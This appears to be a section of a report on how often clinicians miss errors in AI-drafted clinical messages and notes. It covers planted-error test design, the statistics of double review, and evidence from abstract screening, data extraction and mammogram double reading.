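Automation bias has the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates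 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A reviewer's experience therefore matters, but senior doctors can be affected too. The size of the effect may differ for text, because a mammogram rating is a single judgement that the reader accepts or rejects, while a doctor can distrust one statement in a draft reply and keep the rest.

Fluent writing may make the problem worse, because a confident, well-organised paragraph can seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A test would have to put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

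Biro and colleagues also suggest that a plausible answer can stop doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. This would fit the ketoacidosis case. Vomiting and stomach pain occur in both conditions, and the draft had already attributed them to the harmless one.

Time pressure is another plausible cause of missed errors. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey, clinicians who used these tools said they verified about 70% of the AI-drafted content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors checked more. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages, but the survey data cannot distinguish this from carelessness.

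Unread text can't explain all the missed errors. If doctors thoroughly checked 70% of each draft and errors were spread evenly, they would miss 30% of the errors, but the doctors in Biro's experiment missed more than twice as many. Quick reviews can also catch errors. In Seoul, the median time to finish an AI-assisted note was 32 seconds, and five of six doctors still removed the splint. But they had written up the same patient by hand earlier that day, so they knew the case unusually well. None of these studies compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones.

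### Whether omissions are harder to catch

Fox and colleagues point out in their study of omissions that the doctors in the portal experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This does not support the natural assumption that a missing warning, which nothing on the page draws attention to, is harder to notice than a wrong dose.

That comparison is weak because there were only two errors of each kind, which gives 40 chances to catch each kind. With catch rates around 30%, the data are compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate omissions from visible errors. The reply about the child left out an emergency, but it also contained advice about stomach viruses that a doctor could recognise as wrong.

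Fox and colleagues also collected higher figures. In one 2026 study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists looked for words missing from reports, and each caught between 42% and 92% of the missing words. A missing word usually makes a sentence read oddly, so that task is easier than noticing that a grammatical reply omits chest pain.

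Doctors at Davis reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they assessed, more often than any other kind of error. They had been in the room and could compare the draft with what they remembered. Portal reviewers can see the patient's message, which should help them notice an unanswered question but won't help them notice that the draft ignores a kidney test result from March.

On this evidence, a health system should not assume that its reviewers are worse at catching omissions in general. The more useful distinction is probably whether the reviewer has something at hand that would reveal the omission. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for facts that are missing from the right place but appear elsewhere in the document.

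### How many errors to plant in a local test

A health system can measure its own miss rate as Biro and colleagues did, but with more planted errors. A reasonable plan would have 20 reviewers read 100 drafts each, 10 of them with planted errors, for a total of 200 chances to catch an error. At about a minute per draft, the reading would take about 33 hours of staff time in total, plus the time to prepare and score the drafts.

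The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of chances. If reviewers miss a share *p* of the errors in *n* independent chances, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of *p* by approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The next table shows the interval when reviewers miss 60% of the errors. It uses Wilson's method, which is a little more accurate than the formula when samples are small.

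| Chances to catch an error | Missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

The chances are not independent, because a careful doctor will catch more of the ten errors than a careless one. Dividing the number of chances by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* allows for this, where *m* is the number of errors each reviewer sees and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. With ten errors each and a guessed *ρ* of 0.1, the 200 chances are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, so the interval is close to the row for 100. Recruiting more reviewers improves precision more than giving the same reviewers more errors.

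The choice of errors also matters. If all 20 reviewers see the same ten, the result may reflect those ten errors more than the reviewers' ability to catch errors in general. The team could instead prepare 50 faulty drafts and give each one to four reviewers. Because the four would read each draft separately, the team could also measure how often reviewers miss the same errors, which it needs to know to calculate what a second reviewer adds.

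Ten errors per person are too few to rank individuals. A reviewer who misses six of ten could have a true miss rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. The team should tell staff beforehand that nobody will use the results to judge them. Judging them would be unfair, and reviewers who feel threatened will not behave as they normally do.

### Which errors to plant

Including a few errors of every kind would leave too few of each to measure its miss rate precisely. If 200 chances were split equally among five kinds of error, each kind would have only 40, and a measured miss rate of 60% would have an interval from 45% to 74%. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, an experiment on student writing, had 639 people look for 12 planted errors, four of each of three kinds. They caught 54% overall. Even with so many participants, the researchers treated the results for each kind as exploratory,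 because four yes-or-no items were too few to represent a kind of error.

A better choice would be two broad groups with 25 faulty drafts each, one for wrong statements and one for omissions. The health system can then weight the two miss rates by how common each type of error is in its own drafts. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the wrong statements and 70% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their scribe audit but 54% to 86% in other published audits. Different standards for what counts as an error could explain this range. If omissions made up 23% of the errors, the overall miss rate would be 47%. If they made up 86%, it would be 66%.

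Planted errors are best modeled on real ones, such as those from the Davis pilot, which Taylor and colleagues list by severity. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's own, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. At least a few planted errors should be kinds that clinicians seem likely to overlook, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests, so a test of only wrong doses could be too easy.

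Before the test, two experts who know about each error should confirm that it matters and that a reviewer could find it from what is on the screen. An error that can be found only by telephoning the patient doesn't test the reviewer. Producing 25 usable omissions would take about 45 attempts at the success rate Fox and colleagues had when removing facts from clinical notes, though probably fewer in short portal replies.

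### Hiding the errors and scoring the results

A planted error should match the rest of the draft in tone, length and formatting. Reviewers should see it during an ordinary working day, in their usual software and with the usual interruptions, because testing them in a quiet meeting room removes the time pressure. Spreading the 100 drafts over several weeks also makes the faulty ones less conspicuous. If real errors are much rarer than one draft in ten, the measured miss rate will probably be lower than the real one.

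Staff should know that a test will take place, but they don't need to know which drafts belong to it. A warning can change the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified samples with help from an AI system that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. This was a laboratory task, and it measured what people reported rather than what they caught. Giving staff a general notice months ahead is probably a fair compromise between being honest with them and keeping the test realistic.

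Reviewers must be free to discard a draft and write their own reply, as they would in practice. The scorers then check whether the final message still contains the error, without knowing who wrote it. They need rules for partial corrections, such as when a doctor removes the advice about stomach viruses but does not tell the parents to seek urgent care. This would presumably count as a miss under the standard of adequate correction that Biro and colleagues used. The scorers should also record false alarms and any new mistakes, since a reviewer who rewrites every sentence will catch most planted errors but take considerably longer.

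The test is safest for patients in a training copy of the record system that has no connection to the live portal. The team can use old messages that staff have already answered, with names and other identifying details changed. Before the first session, someone should press "send" on a dummy message and confirm that it goes nowhere. Even if the training copy cannot reproduce a normal inbox, mixing planted drafts into live work is a bad idea, because if the filter failed once, a worried parent could receive the planted advice about stomach viruses. After the test, the team should show each reviewer the planted errors and the correct answers, so that nobody remembers the outdated vaccination guidance as true, and then delete the faulty drafts.

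## Calculating what a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers miss errors independently, the share that both miss is the product of their two miss rates:

pair's miss rate = first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate

If one reviewer misses 60% of errors and another independently misses 50%, both will miss the same 30%. "Independently" has a stricter meaning here than in "independent double review". Two people who never see each other's findings may still tend to miss the same errors, for example because some errors are hard for everyone. The product rule only works if one reviewer missing an error does not change the probability that the other will miss it.

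### Pairing the doctors in the portal experiment

The 20 doctors in Biro's portal experiment worked alone, but their results show how pairs would have done. There are 190 possible pairs of these doctors. If 14 doctors missed an error, both doctors missed it in 91 of those pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2). The table covers 13 to 15 doctors, the range Epocrates reported.

| Doctors who missed the error | Both miss it | Only one catches it | Both catch it |
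|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 15 of 20 | 55% | 39% | 5% |

Fifteen of the 20 doctors (75%) missed the child's ketoacidosis. In 55% of pairs, both doctors would have missed it. Even in groups of three, all the doctors would have missed it 40% of the time.

The earlier examples assumed that a second reviewer catches half of what the first one missed. The doctors in this experiment would have caught only 26% to 37% of it.

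The sample is also very small. The interval for one doctor missing the ketoacidosis is 53% to 89%, which becomes 28% to 79% for a pair. Two doctors who edit the same draft also produce two replies, so someone has to choose between them or combine them, and the pair only does better than one doctor if that person keeps the correction.

### Why an average miss rate is misleading

The product rule works well for the portal experiment because the calculation treats each error separately. It gives 56% for the ketoacidosis error, almost the same as counting the pairs. The rule can be very inaccurate when the miss rate is an average over easy and hard errors.

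In the paediatric trial that Yesil described, clinicians missed 20 of 44 errors (45%). Squaring that rate gives an estimate that a pair would miss 21%. Squaring the rate for each kind of error and then averaging the results gives an estimate of 28%.

| | One reviewer misses | Two reviewers miss | Errors left after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 unsupported additions | 18% | 3% | 0.7 |
| 22 wrong abbreviations | 73% | 53% | 11.6 |
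| All 44, calculated by kind | 45% | 28% | 12.4 |
| All 44, calculated from the average | 45% | 21% | 9.1 |

One reviewer leaves 20 errors. If we use the average, we estimate that a second would remove 11 of them, but calculating separately for each kind of error gives an estimate of about 8. Almost all of the remaining errors would be abbreviations, which the second reviewer is no better at noticing than the first.

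The gap between 21% and 28% follows from a general rule. If two equally good reviewers have the same chance *p* of missing a particular error, and *p* varies from error to error, then

pair's miss rate = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. In this trial each kind of error is 27 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.27², or about 0.07, which accounts for the 7-point gap.

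Even 28% is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that all 22 abbreviations were equally hard to spot. Some may have been obvious and others nearly impossible. In the most extreme case, every clinician would catch the same 24 errors and miss the same 20, and a second reviewer would add nothing. On these figures, a pair of similar clinicians would miss between 28% and 45% of the errors.

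Variation in difficulty can also work in a health system's favour if the two reviewers have different strengths. Suppose a pharmacist misses 20% of wrong doses and 80% of overlooked diagnoses, a doctor does the reverse, and the two kinds of error are equally common. Each misses 50% overall, so the product of the averages is 25%. But for each kind of error the pair misses only 20% × 80%, or 16%. Two doctors with the same weakness would miss 34%. (These numbers are invented.)

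### Formulas from nuclear power plants

Nuclear safety analysts have long estimated how often one person makes a mistake and a second fails to catch it. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) call it "most unusual" for the product rule to hold in such cases. They divide dependence into five levels, from zero to complete.

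They illustrate the levels with someone preparing a tax return. If the person checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction, dependence is high. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers dependence, but a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day helps with the arithmetic but much less with an ambiguous instruction on the form, which the person will probably misread the same way again. A wrongly expanded abbreviation seems more like misreading the ambiguous instruction than like an arithmetic error.

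*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the handbook's formulas. In the table below, *N* is the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, and each formula gives the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed. Multiplying that chance by the first reviewer's miss rate gives the pair's miss rate. The last two columns assume both reviewers have the same ordinary miss rate.

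| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | Pair's miss rate if each misses two thirds | Pair's miss rate if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 44% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 46% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 48% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 56% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 67% | 10% |

Low or moderate dependence makes little difference for reviewers as unreliable as the doctors in the portal experiment, because a second reviewer who misses two thirds of errors adds only modest protection even if independent. Dependence matters far more for good reviewers. If each misses 10% of errors, high dependence leaves more than five times as many errors as the product rule predicts.

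The three middle formulas are weighted averages of *N* and certain failure. Certain failure gets a weight of 5% at low dependence, about 14% at moderate and 50% at high. Swain and Guttmann chose these weights by judgement. They had tried spacing the levels roughly evenly, at 25%, 50% and 75%, but thought this put low dependence too far from zero. They called their chosen weights interim and told analysts to use real data wherever any existed. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

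Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from data, using records of students starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of steps in the procedure, the weights ranged from about 20% to 100%, mostly well above the handbook's low and moderate levels. However, each estimate came from only one or two trials in which both steps went wrong, and Yang and Park had to take the failure rate without dependence from another source. A later step in a procedure also differs from a second person's check. In 2021, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer method for examining how one failure changes the conditions for the next action.

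The same weight can describe the paediatric trial. If a pair misses 28% of the errors and one clinician misses 45%, the second clinician misses 62% of the errors that the first one missed. The weight is then

(0.62 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45)

or about 30%, between moderate and high dependence. Differences in difficulty between the two kinds of error are enough to produce this, even if the clinicians never speak to each other.

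The formulas can give an impossible result when one reviewer is better than the other. If one misses 70% of errors and the other 40%, starting with the weaker reviewer under high dependence gives 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, as the share both miss. Two people reading separately cannot both miss more than the 40% that the better one misses. Starting with the better reviewer gives 0.40 × 0.85, or 34%, which avoids the problem.

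### Measuring dependence in a local test

A health system can measure the dependence between reviewers, rather than guess it, by running a test with planted errors. In the plan described earlier, the team prepares 50 faulty drafts and gives each one to four reviewers. Four reviewers make six pairs, so for each draft the team can count the pairs in which both reviewers missed the error. The results below are invented.

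| Reviewers who missed the error | Number of drafts | Pairs in which both missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 of 4 | 8 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 of 4 | 12 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 of 4 | 13 | 6 of 6 |

The reviewers missed 120 of their 200 chances to catch an error, or 60%, so the product rule predicts that pairs would miss 36%. Averaging the last column over all 50 drafts gives 42%. Most of that 42% comes from the 13 errors that all four reviewers missed, which the team should look at individually. If most of them are wrong abbreviations, a list of the clinic's approved abbreviations might help more than another reviewer.

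With only 50 drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the 42% runs from about 31% to 53%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the reviewers clearly did not miss errors independently. If they had, all four would have missed about 6 of the 50 errors, and all four would have caught about 1. In the table, all four missed 13 and all four caught 5. Even this rough measurement is a better guide than choosing one of the five levels by intuition.

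### When only one reviewer objects

A pair catches an error if at least one member notices it, but the patient benefits only if someone then corrects the message. In 39% to 48% of pairs in the portal experiment, one doctor would have corrected the error and the other would have left it in, so the health system needs a rule for these cases.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, reviewer A finds 20 errors and reviewer B finds 18, including 8 that A also found. Suppose each reviewer also raises 10 false alarms, and 2 of A's are on the same text as 2 of B's. Under arbitration, a third person would judge the 38 flags that only one reviewer raised, of which 22 are real errors and 16 are false alarms. Suppose this person upholds 18 of the real errors and 4 of the false alarms.

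| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors left | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A alone | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Act if either reviewer flags | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| Act only if both flag | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Send disagreements to a third person | 26 | 24 | 6 |

Correcting a draft only when both reviewers object leaves more errors than having one reviewer. The portal experiment supports this, since both doctors would have corrected the ketoacidosis error in only 5% of pairs. A health system is unlikely to adopt this rule on purpose, but it could arise by habit if a junior reviewer drops an objection whenever a senior colleague sees no problem.

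Acting on a flag from either reviewer leaves the fewest errors, provided that staff check the patient's record before making changes. The 18 false alarms then take some time but do no harm. If staff instead rewrite whatever is flagged without checking, they could introduce up to 18 new errors, for a total of 38. Doing the same with Reviewer A's flags alone could leave up to 40 errors, so the second reviewer's benefit would shrink from 10 errors to 2.

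Arbitration avoids most of the false alarms, but its benefit depends on the arbitrator's accuracy. If the arbitrator wrongly dismissed 10 of the 22 real errors, 30 would remain, the same number that Reviewer A leaves alone. Even a perfect arbitrator would leave 20, because the errors that both reviewers missed never reach arbitration.

A health system could also use different rules for different flags. Any flag about a dose, an allergy or an urgent symptom could trigger a check of the record, and a third person could settle disputes about less dangerous content.

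### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

In live work there is no complete list of the errors, so nobody knows how many both reviewers missed. Capture-recapture estimates that number from the overlap between the errors each reviewer found. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

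For reviewers, the equivalent calculation is

estimated total errors = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common

In the example above, this gives 20 × 18 ÷ 8, or 45 errors. The pair found 30 different errors, which leaves an estimated 15 that neither reviewer found. The actual number missed is 20, so the estimate is somewhat low, but it is much closer than assuming that the pair found everything.

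The method has the same weakness as the product rule when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose two clinicians with the miss rates from the paediatric trial look for its 44 errors. On average, each would find 18 unsupported additions and 6 wrong abbreviations. Of these, both would find 14.7 additions and 1.6 abbreviations.

The formula gives the correct total of 22 when applied to each kind of error separately. When applied to all the errors together, it gives 24 × 24 ÷ 16.4, or about 35 errors instead of 44. Together the clinicians would have found about 32, so the combined estimate leaves only 4 errors unfound when there are really 12. The additions, which are easy to catch, make up most of the overlap and make the pair look more thorough than it is.

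### The Dutch discharge letters

The Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* is a useful example because two clinicians judged each letter separately, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. The pairs came from a pool of four junior and four senior clinicians. For each letter, they answered "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

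| | Both trusted it | One distrusted it | Both distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 AI letters | 249 | 34 | 9 |
| 292 physicians' letters | 279 | 13 | 0 |

At least one reviewer distrusted 43 of the AI letters, and both distrusted 9 of those. The formula requires each reviewer's total, but the published counts don't show how the other 34 letters divide between the two. If they split evenly, each reviewer distrusted 26 letters (17 plus the shared 9). The estimate is then 26 × 26 ÷ 9, or about 75 problem letters, including 32 that both reviewers trusted.

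An overlap of nine letters is too small for a precise estimate. A small-sample version of the formula gives 72, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45 to 99.

A more basic difficulty is that distrust does not prove an error. The reviewers had no scoring guide for the trust question and no access to the full patient record, and some were judging letters from outside their specialty. The AI letters averaged 124 words and the physicians' letters 204, so a reviewer might distrust a letter merely because it seemed brief. The researchers also suggest that clinicians may recognise a model's style and trust the text less for that reason.

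The answers were not arbitrary, though. If each reviewer had picked 26 of the 292 letters at random, they would have agreed on about two, but they agreed on nine. Twenty of the AI letters also had serious gaps, scoring 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of those left out the clinical course (what happened to the patient in hospital).

The estimate of 75 relies on several assumptions, and the errors they introduce do not all go in the same direction.

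| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every distrusted letter has a real problem | A reviewer dislikes the style of a sound letter | Usually too high |
| The 34 disputed letters split evenly | One reviewer in each pair is much stricter | Too high |
| All problem letters are equally easy to recognise | Some have glaring gaps and others subtle ones | Too low |
| Both reviewers distrust a letter for the same reason | One notices a missing drug and the other a missing appointment | Too low as a count of separate problems |
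| Reviewers have some chance of noticing every problem | The letter contradicts a record they cannot see | Too low |
| Neither reviewer influences the other | The second reviewer hears what the first one found | Usually too low |

Some of these effects are large. If 10 of the 34 disputed letters were fine and the other 24 split evenly, the estimate would fall from 75 to 49. If the 34 instead split 30 to 4, the estimate would be 56.

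Capture-recapture cannot estimate how many problems there were that neither reviewer could have noticed. The reviewers reported no invented or implausible information in the AI letters, but without the record they could hardly have recognised a plausible invention. For example, a letter that gives the wrong dose of a common drug would look normal.

The last assumption probably held in the Dutch study, where the clinicians gave their ratings separately. It would fail in a primed review, where the second reviewer has seen the first one's findings and tends to confirm them. This increases the overlap and makes it seem that few errors remain. A health system that used the method on such reviews could conclude that its checking was excellent when the second reviewer was mostly agreeing with the first.

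Among the physicians' letters, 13 had one sceptical reviewer and none had two. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. The small-sample version gives about 55 problem letters if the 13 split six to seven between the reviewers, but that estimate means very little without any overlap to support it. The 13 could just as well reflect individual taste.

A health system could get better estimates by comparing the individual errors each reviewer found, instead of asking whether they trust the whole letter. An adjudicator with access to the record would first remove the false alarms, and the team would then apply the formula separately to each kind of error. The team can check the method on the drafts with planted errors, where it knows the true total. If the formula estimates 40 errors in a set that contains 50, the estimates for live drafts are probably too low as well.

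## What comparisons of one reader with two have found

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of one reviewer with two on AI-written portal replies, discharge documents, clinic letters, visit notes or other clinical text. PubMed and the main preprint servers appear to hold none. Researchers have made such comparisons for other kinds of checking, including screening research abstracts, copying data out of papers and reading mammograms. A second person reduced errors in each, but by very different amounts.

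### Studies of AI text that use two clinicians

Many studies have two clinicians rate each AI-written document to measure the model's performance. These studies don't test double review, because nobody corrects the documents and there is no comparison group with a single reviewer.

Farrow and colleagues had two reviewers judge each altered answer. Each reviewer saw the original and altered answers together, with the changed passage highlighted. Because nobody had to look for the errors, the results show how often two clinicians agree that an error matters, but not how often a second clinician would find an error that the first overlooked. The two clinicians who checked samples for Fox and colleagues likewise judged only passages that software had already picked out.

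The two randomised trials described earlier, one by Takayama and colleagues and one in the paediatric emergency department, compared AI drafts with other ways of writing the documents. Neither tested whether a second reviewer would have improved the result.

The simulation by Song and colleagues comes closest to comparing one reader with two, because six doctors separately edited the same drafts. Only one doctor left in the invented splint and dressing, so any pair would have included at least one who removed them. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one error, which most of the doctors caught on their own.

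A direct trial would not need to be very large. If *p*₁ is the miss rate of single reviewers and *p*₂ the miss rate of pairs, the number of planted errors needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the invented results of the local test described earlier, single reviewers missed 60% of errors and pairs missed 42%. With those rates, each group would need about 117 errors. If each reviewer or pair sees ten errors and their results are as similar as assumed before, the number rises to about 220. One large health system could probably run a trial of that size.

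### Screening research abstracts

A systematic review begins with a database search that can return thousands of abstracts. The reviewers then discard the irrelevant ones. If they discard a relevant study by mistake, it may never enter the review. Most organisations that produce such reviews therefore recommend that two people screen the abstracts independently.

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a 2020 trial by Gartlehner and colleagues that measured the benefit of a second reader. On an online platform for volunteers, 280 people made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts. Each participant completed a training exercise and then screened 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic, with no time limit. The correct answers came from two published systematic reviews.

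A single screener missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and two screeners missed 2.5%, so the second caught about four fifths of what the first had missed. If their misses were independent, the product rule would give 1.8% for two screeners, so they were not far from independent.

Adding a second screener also raised the share of irrelevant abstracts that were kept from 20.8% to 31.3%, which suggests that an abstract was kept if either person wanted to keep it. In a systematic review, such false alarms mean reading more full papers, and with patient messages they would mean checking the record more often.

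The trial randomly assigned people to topics, not to working alone or in pairs. About 12 people screened each abstract, and the result for two screeners apparently comes from combining their separate decisions. It therefore has the same limitation as pairing the doctors in the portal experiment, which is that people may behave differently when they know a colleague will read the same item.

The answer key is also imperfect because it contains only the studies that the original review teams included. If those teams missed a relevant study, a screener who also rejected it would be scored as correct.

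A broader review found that the benefit of a second screener depends heavily on who the first one is. In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) collected four evaluations covering 23 screenings by nine people. Compared with double screening, a single screener missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced screeners and 13% for the three with less experience.

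According to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, the studies missed by single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings in one evaluation, but changed nothing in another evaluation. The same less experienced person had done all three of those screenings. An average miss rate would hide a reviewer like this, whose work would especially benefit from a second reviewer.

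### Copying data out of papers

Once they have chosen the studies, reviewers extract the data, for example by entering how many patients in each group had a side effect. *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, a 2006 trial by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, used two people in both groups. The trial is often cited as a comparison of single and double extraction, but "single" is a misleading name for its first method, in which one person filled in the form and a second verified it. In double extraction, two people filled in separate forms and then settled the differences. The trial therefore compared a second person who saw the first person's entries with one who worked independently.

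*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a comparison of data extraction with verification and independent extraction. Teams extracted data from 30 trials belonging to six meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials). Their work was checked against another extraction, which an experienced statistician had verified. The error rate was 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent extraction. The combined treatment effects hardly changed, so most of the additional errors had little effect on the conclusions.

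Buscemi's team reported the gap as a relative difference of 21.7%, meaning that verification left about a fifth more errors. In the text of their review, Mathes and colleagues call it a "risk difference", which would mean 21.7 percentage points. One member of their team had extracted the data and another had verified them. The number is correct, which may be why nobody noticed the wrong label.

A larger trial found an even smaller advantage for independent extraction. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, using each of three methods on two articles. The error rate was 16% with ordinary verification, 15% with independent extraction, and 17% with verification helped by software that linked each entry to its place in the article. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues add in *Data Abstraction Assistant,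 a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* that a typical form had 121 items and that two investigators supplied the answer key. Both omitted and incorrect entries counted as errors.

These two trials show what independence adds when there is already a second person, but little about what the second person adds. The best evidence on that comes from *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). At three centres in China, 99 postgraduate students each began extracting four numbers per paper from two sets of ten papers, and nearly all completed both sets. The researchers then randomly paired 86 students, and each pair compared their entries and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

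| | One student | After comparing with a second |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| Papers on drug treatments with an error | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Papers on other treatments with an error | 59.9% | 39.5% |

The answer key was unusually good because the team had checked it four times, but the comparison of one student with two is weaker. The study randomised which set of papers each student did first. Both students in a pair worked alone before comparing results, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading a paper, which a student could have done alone. Because the participants were students, many of them reading in a second language, their error rates may not apply to experienced reviewers.

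The share of papers with a wrong number fell from 52.1% to 29.5%, but the share with a mismatch, such as the right number entered for the wrong group of patients, went from 10.2% to 12.7%, a change small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on whether the numbers were correct and forgot to check where they belonged. If both students put 14 infections in the wrong column, their forms agree and they have nothing to discuss. Two reviewers could miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation in an AI draft in the same way.

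### Two readers for every mammogram

The largest body of evidence on double review comes from breast cancer screening, where a reader looks at each woman's mammogram and decides whether to recall her for further tests. In double reading, two trained readers generally decide separately. If they disagree, either a third reader decides (arbitration) or the two discuss the case (consensus). Double reading aims to find more cancers without recalling every woman whom either reader flagged.

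The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled studies that compared two readers with one. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear result and before the next screening.

| Per 100,000 mammograms | One reader | Two readers | 95% confidence interval for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 460 | 497 | 474 to 524 |
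| Interval cancers | 220 | 172 | 141 to 209 |
| Women recalled | 6,030 | 6,512 | 5,970 to 7,115 |
| False positives | 5,540 | 5,983 | 5,429 to 6,593 |

The first row draws on seven studies with 593,318 mammograms, and the others on three or four. The rows cannot be added together because they use different sets of studies. The evidence is of moderate certainty for cancers found and interval cancers, but of low certainty for recalls and false positives, where there may be no real increase.

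None of the studies measured whether double reading reduced deaths. Ten members of the guideline panel called the benefit of the extra detection small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

Three of the studies also provide an estimate of sensitivity, the share of all cancers that readers found. It was 75% for one reader and 83% for two. The second reader and the arbitration therefore removed about a third of the misses, lowering the miss rate from 25% to 17%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and these three studies used film, which most European programmes have replaced with digital images.

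Digital programmes still show a gain from a second reader. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 digital mammograms, which the second radiologist read without knowing the first one's decision. The first radiologist's recalls identified 616 cancers. The second reading added 612 recalls, of which 82 were cancers and 530 were false alarms. About one in five of the first reader's recalls was a cancer, compared with about one in seven of the additional ones.

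A smaller Spanish study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, followed 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sensitivity was 94.8% with two readers and 87.8% with one. Consensus or arbitration was needed for 5.6% of the mammograms. The study lists 16 interval cancers under double reading and 27 under single reading. The 11 additional interval cancers under single reading are apparently the ones that only double reading found, counted as if they would have appeared later. The lower number of interval cancers is therefore not a separate benefit from the higher number of cancers detected.

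The European Commission's panel noted that double reading has more benefit when readers are less experienced. When both readers see at least 5,000 mammograms a year, double reading increases recalls and false positives. As of July 2026, the Commission's guidelines still suggest double reading for organised screening programmes, but the recommendation is conditional, which means the panel was less sure of it than of a strong one. The Commission also suggests that each reader see between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year.

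### What would carry over to AI drafts

The results are easier to compare when expressed as the share of one person's errors that a second person removes. The last row uses the calculated pairs from the portal experiment.

| Task | Errors one person leaves | Errors two people leave | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 13.4% | 2.5% | 81% |
| Mammograms, Spanish digital study | 12.2% | 5.2% | 57% |
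| Extracting data, students in China | 35.2% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Mammograms, three film studies | 25% | 17% | 32% |
| AI portal replies, calculated pairs | 65% to 75% | 41% to 55% | 26% to 37% |

The percentages in the middle columns measure different things, such as missed cancers and wrong entries. The mammogram and extraction figures include errors that people made when settling disagreements, whereas the portal figures count an error as fixed whenever either doctor corrects it. The real gain on portal replies could therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

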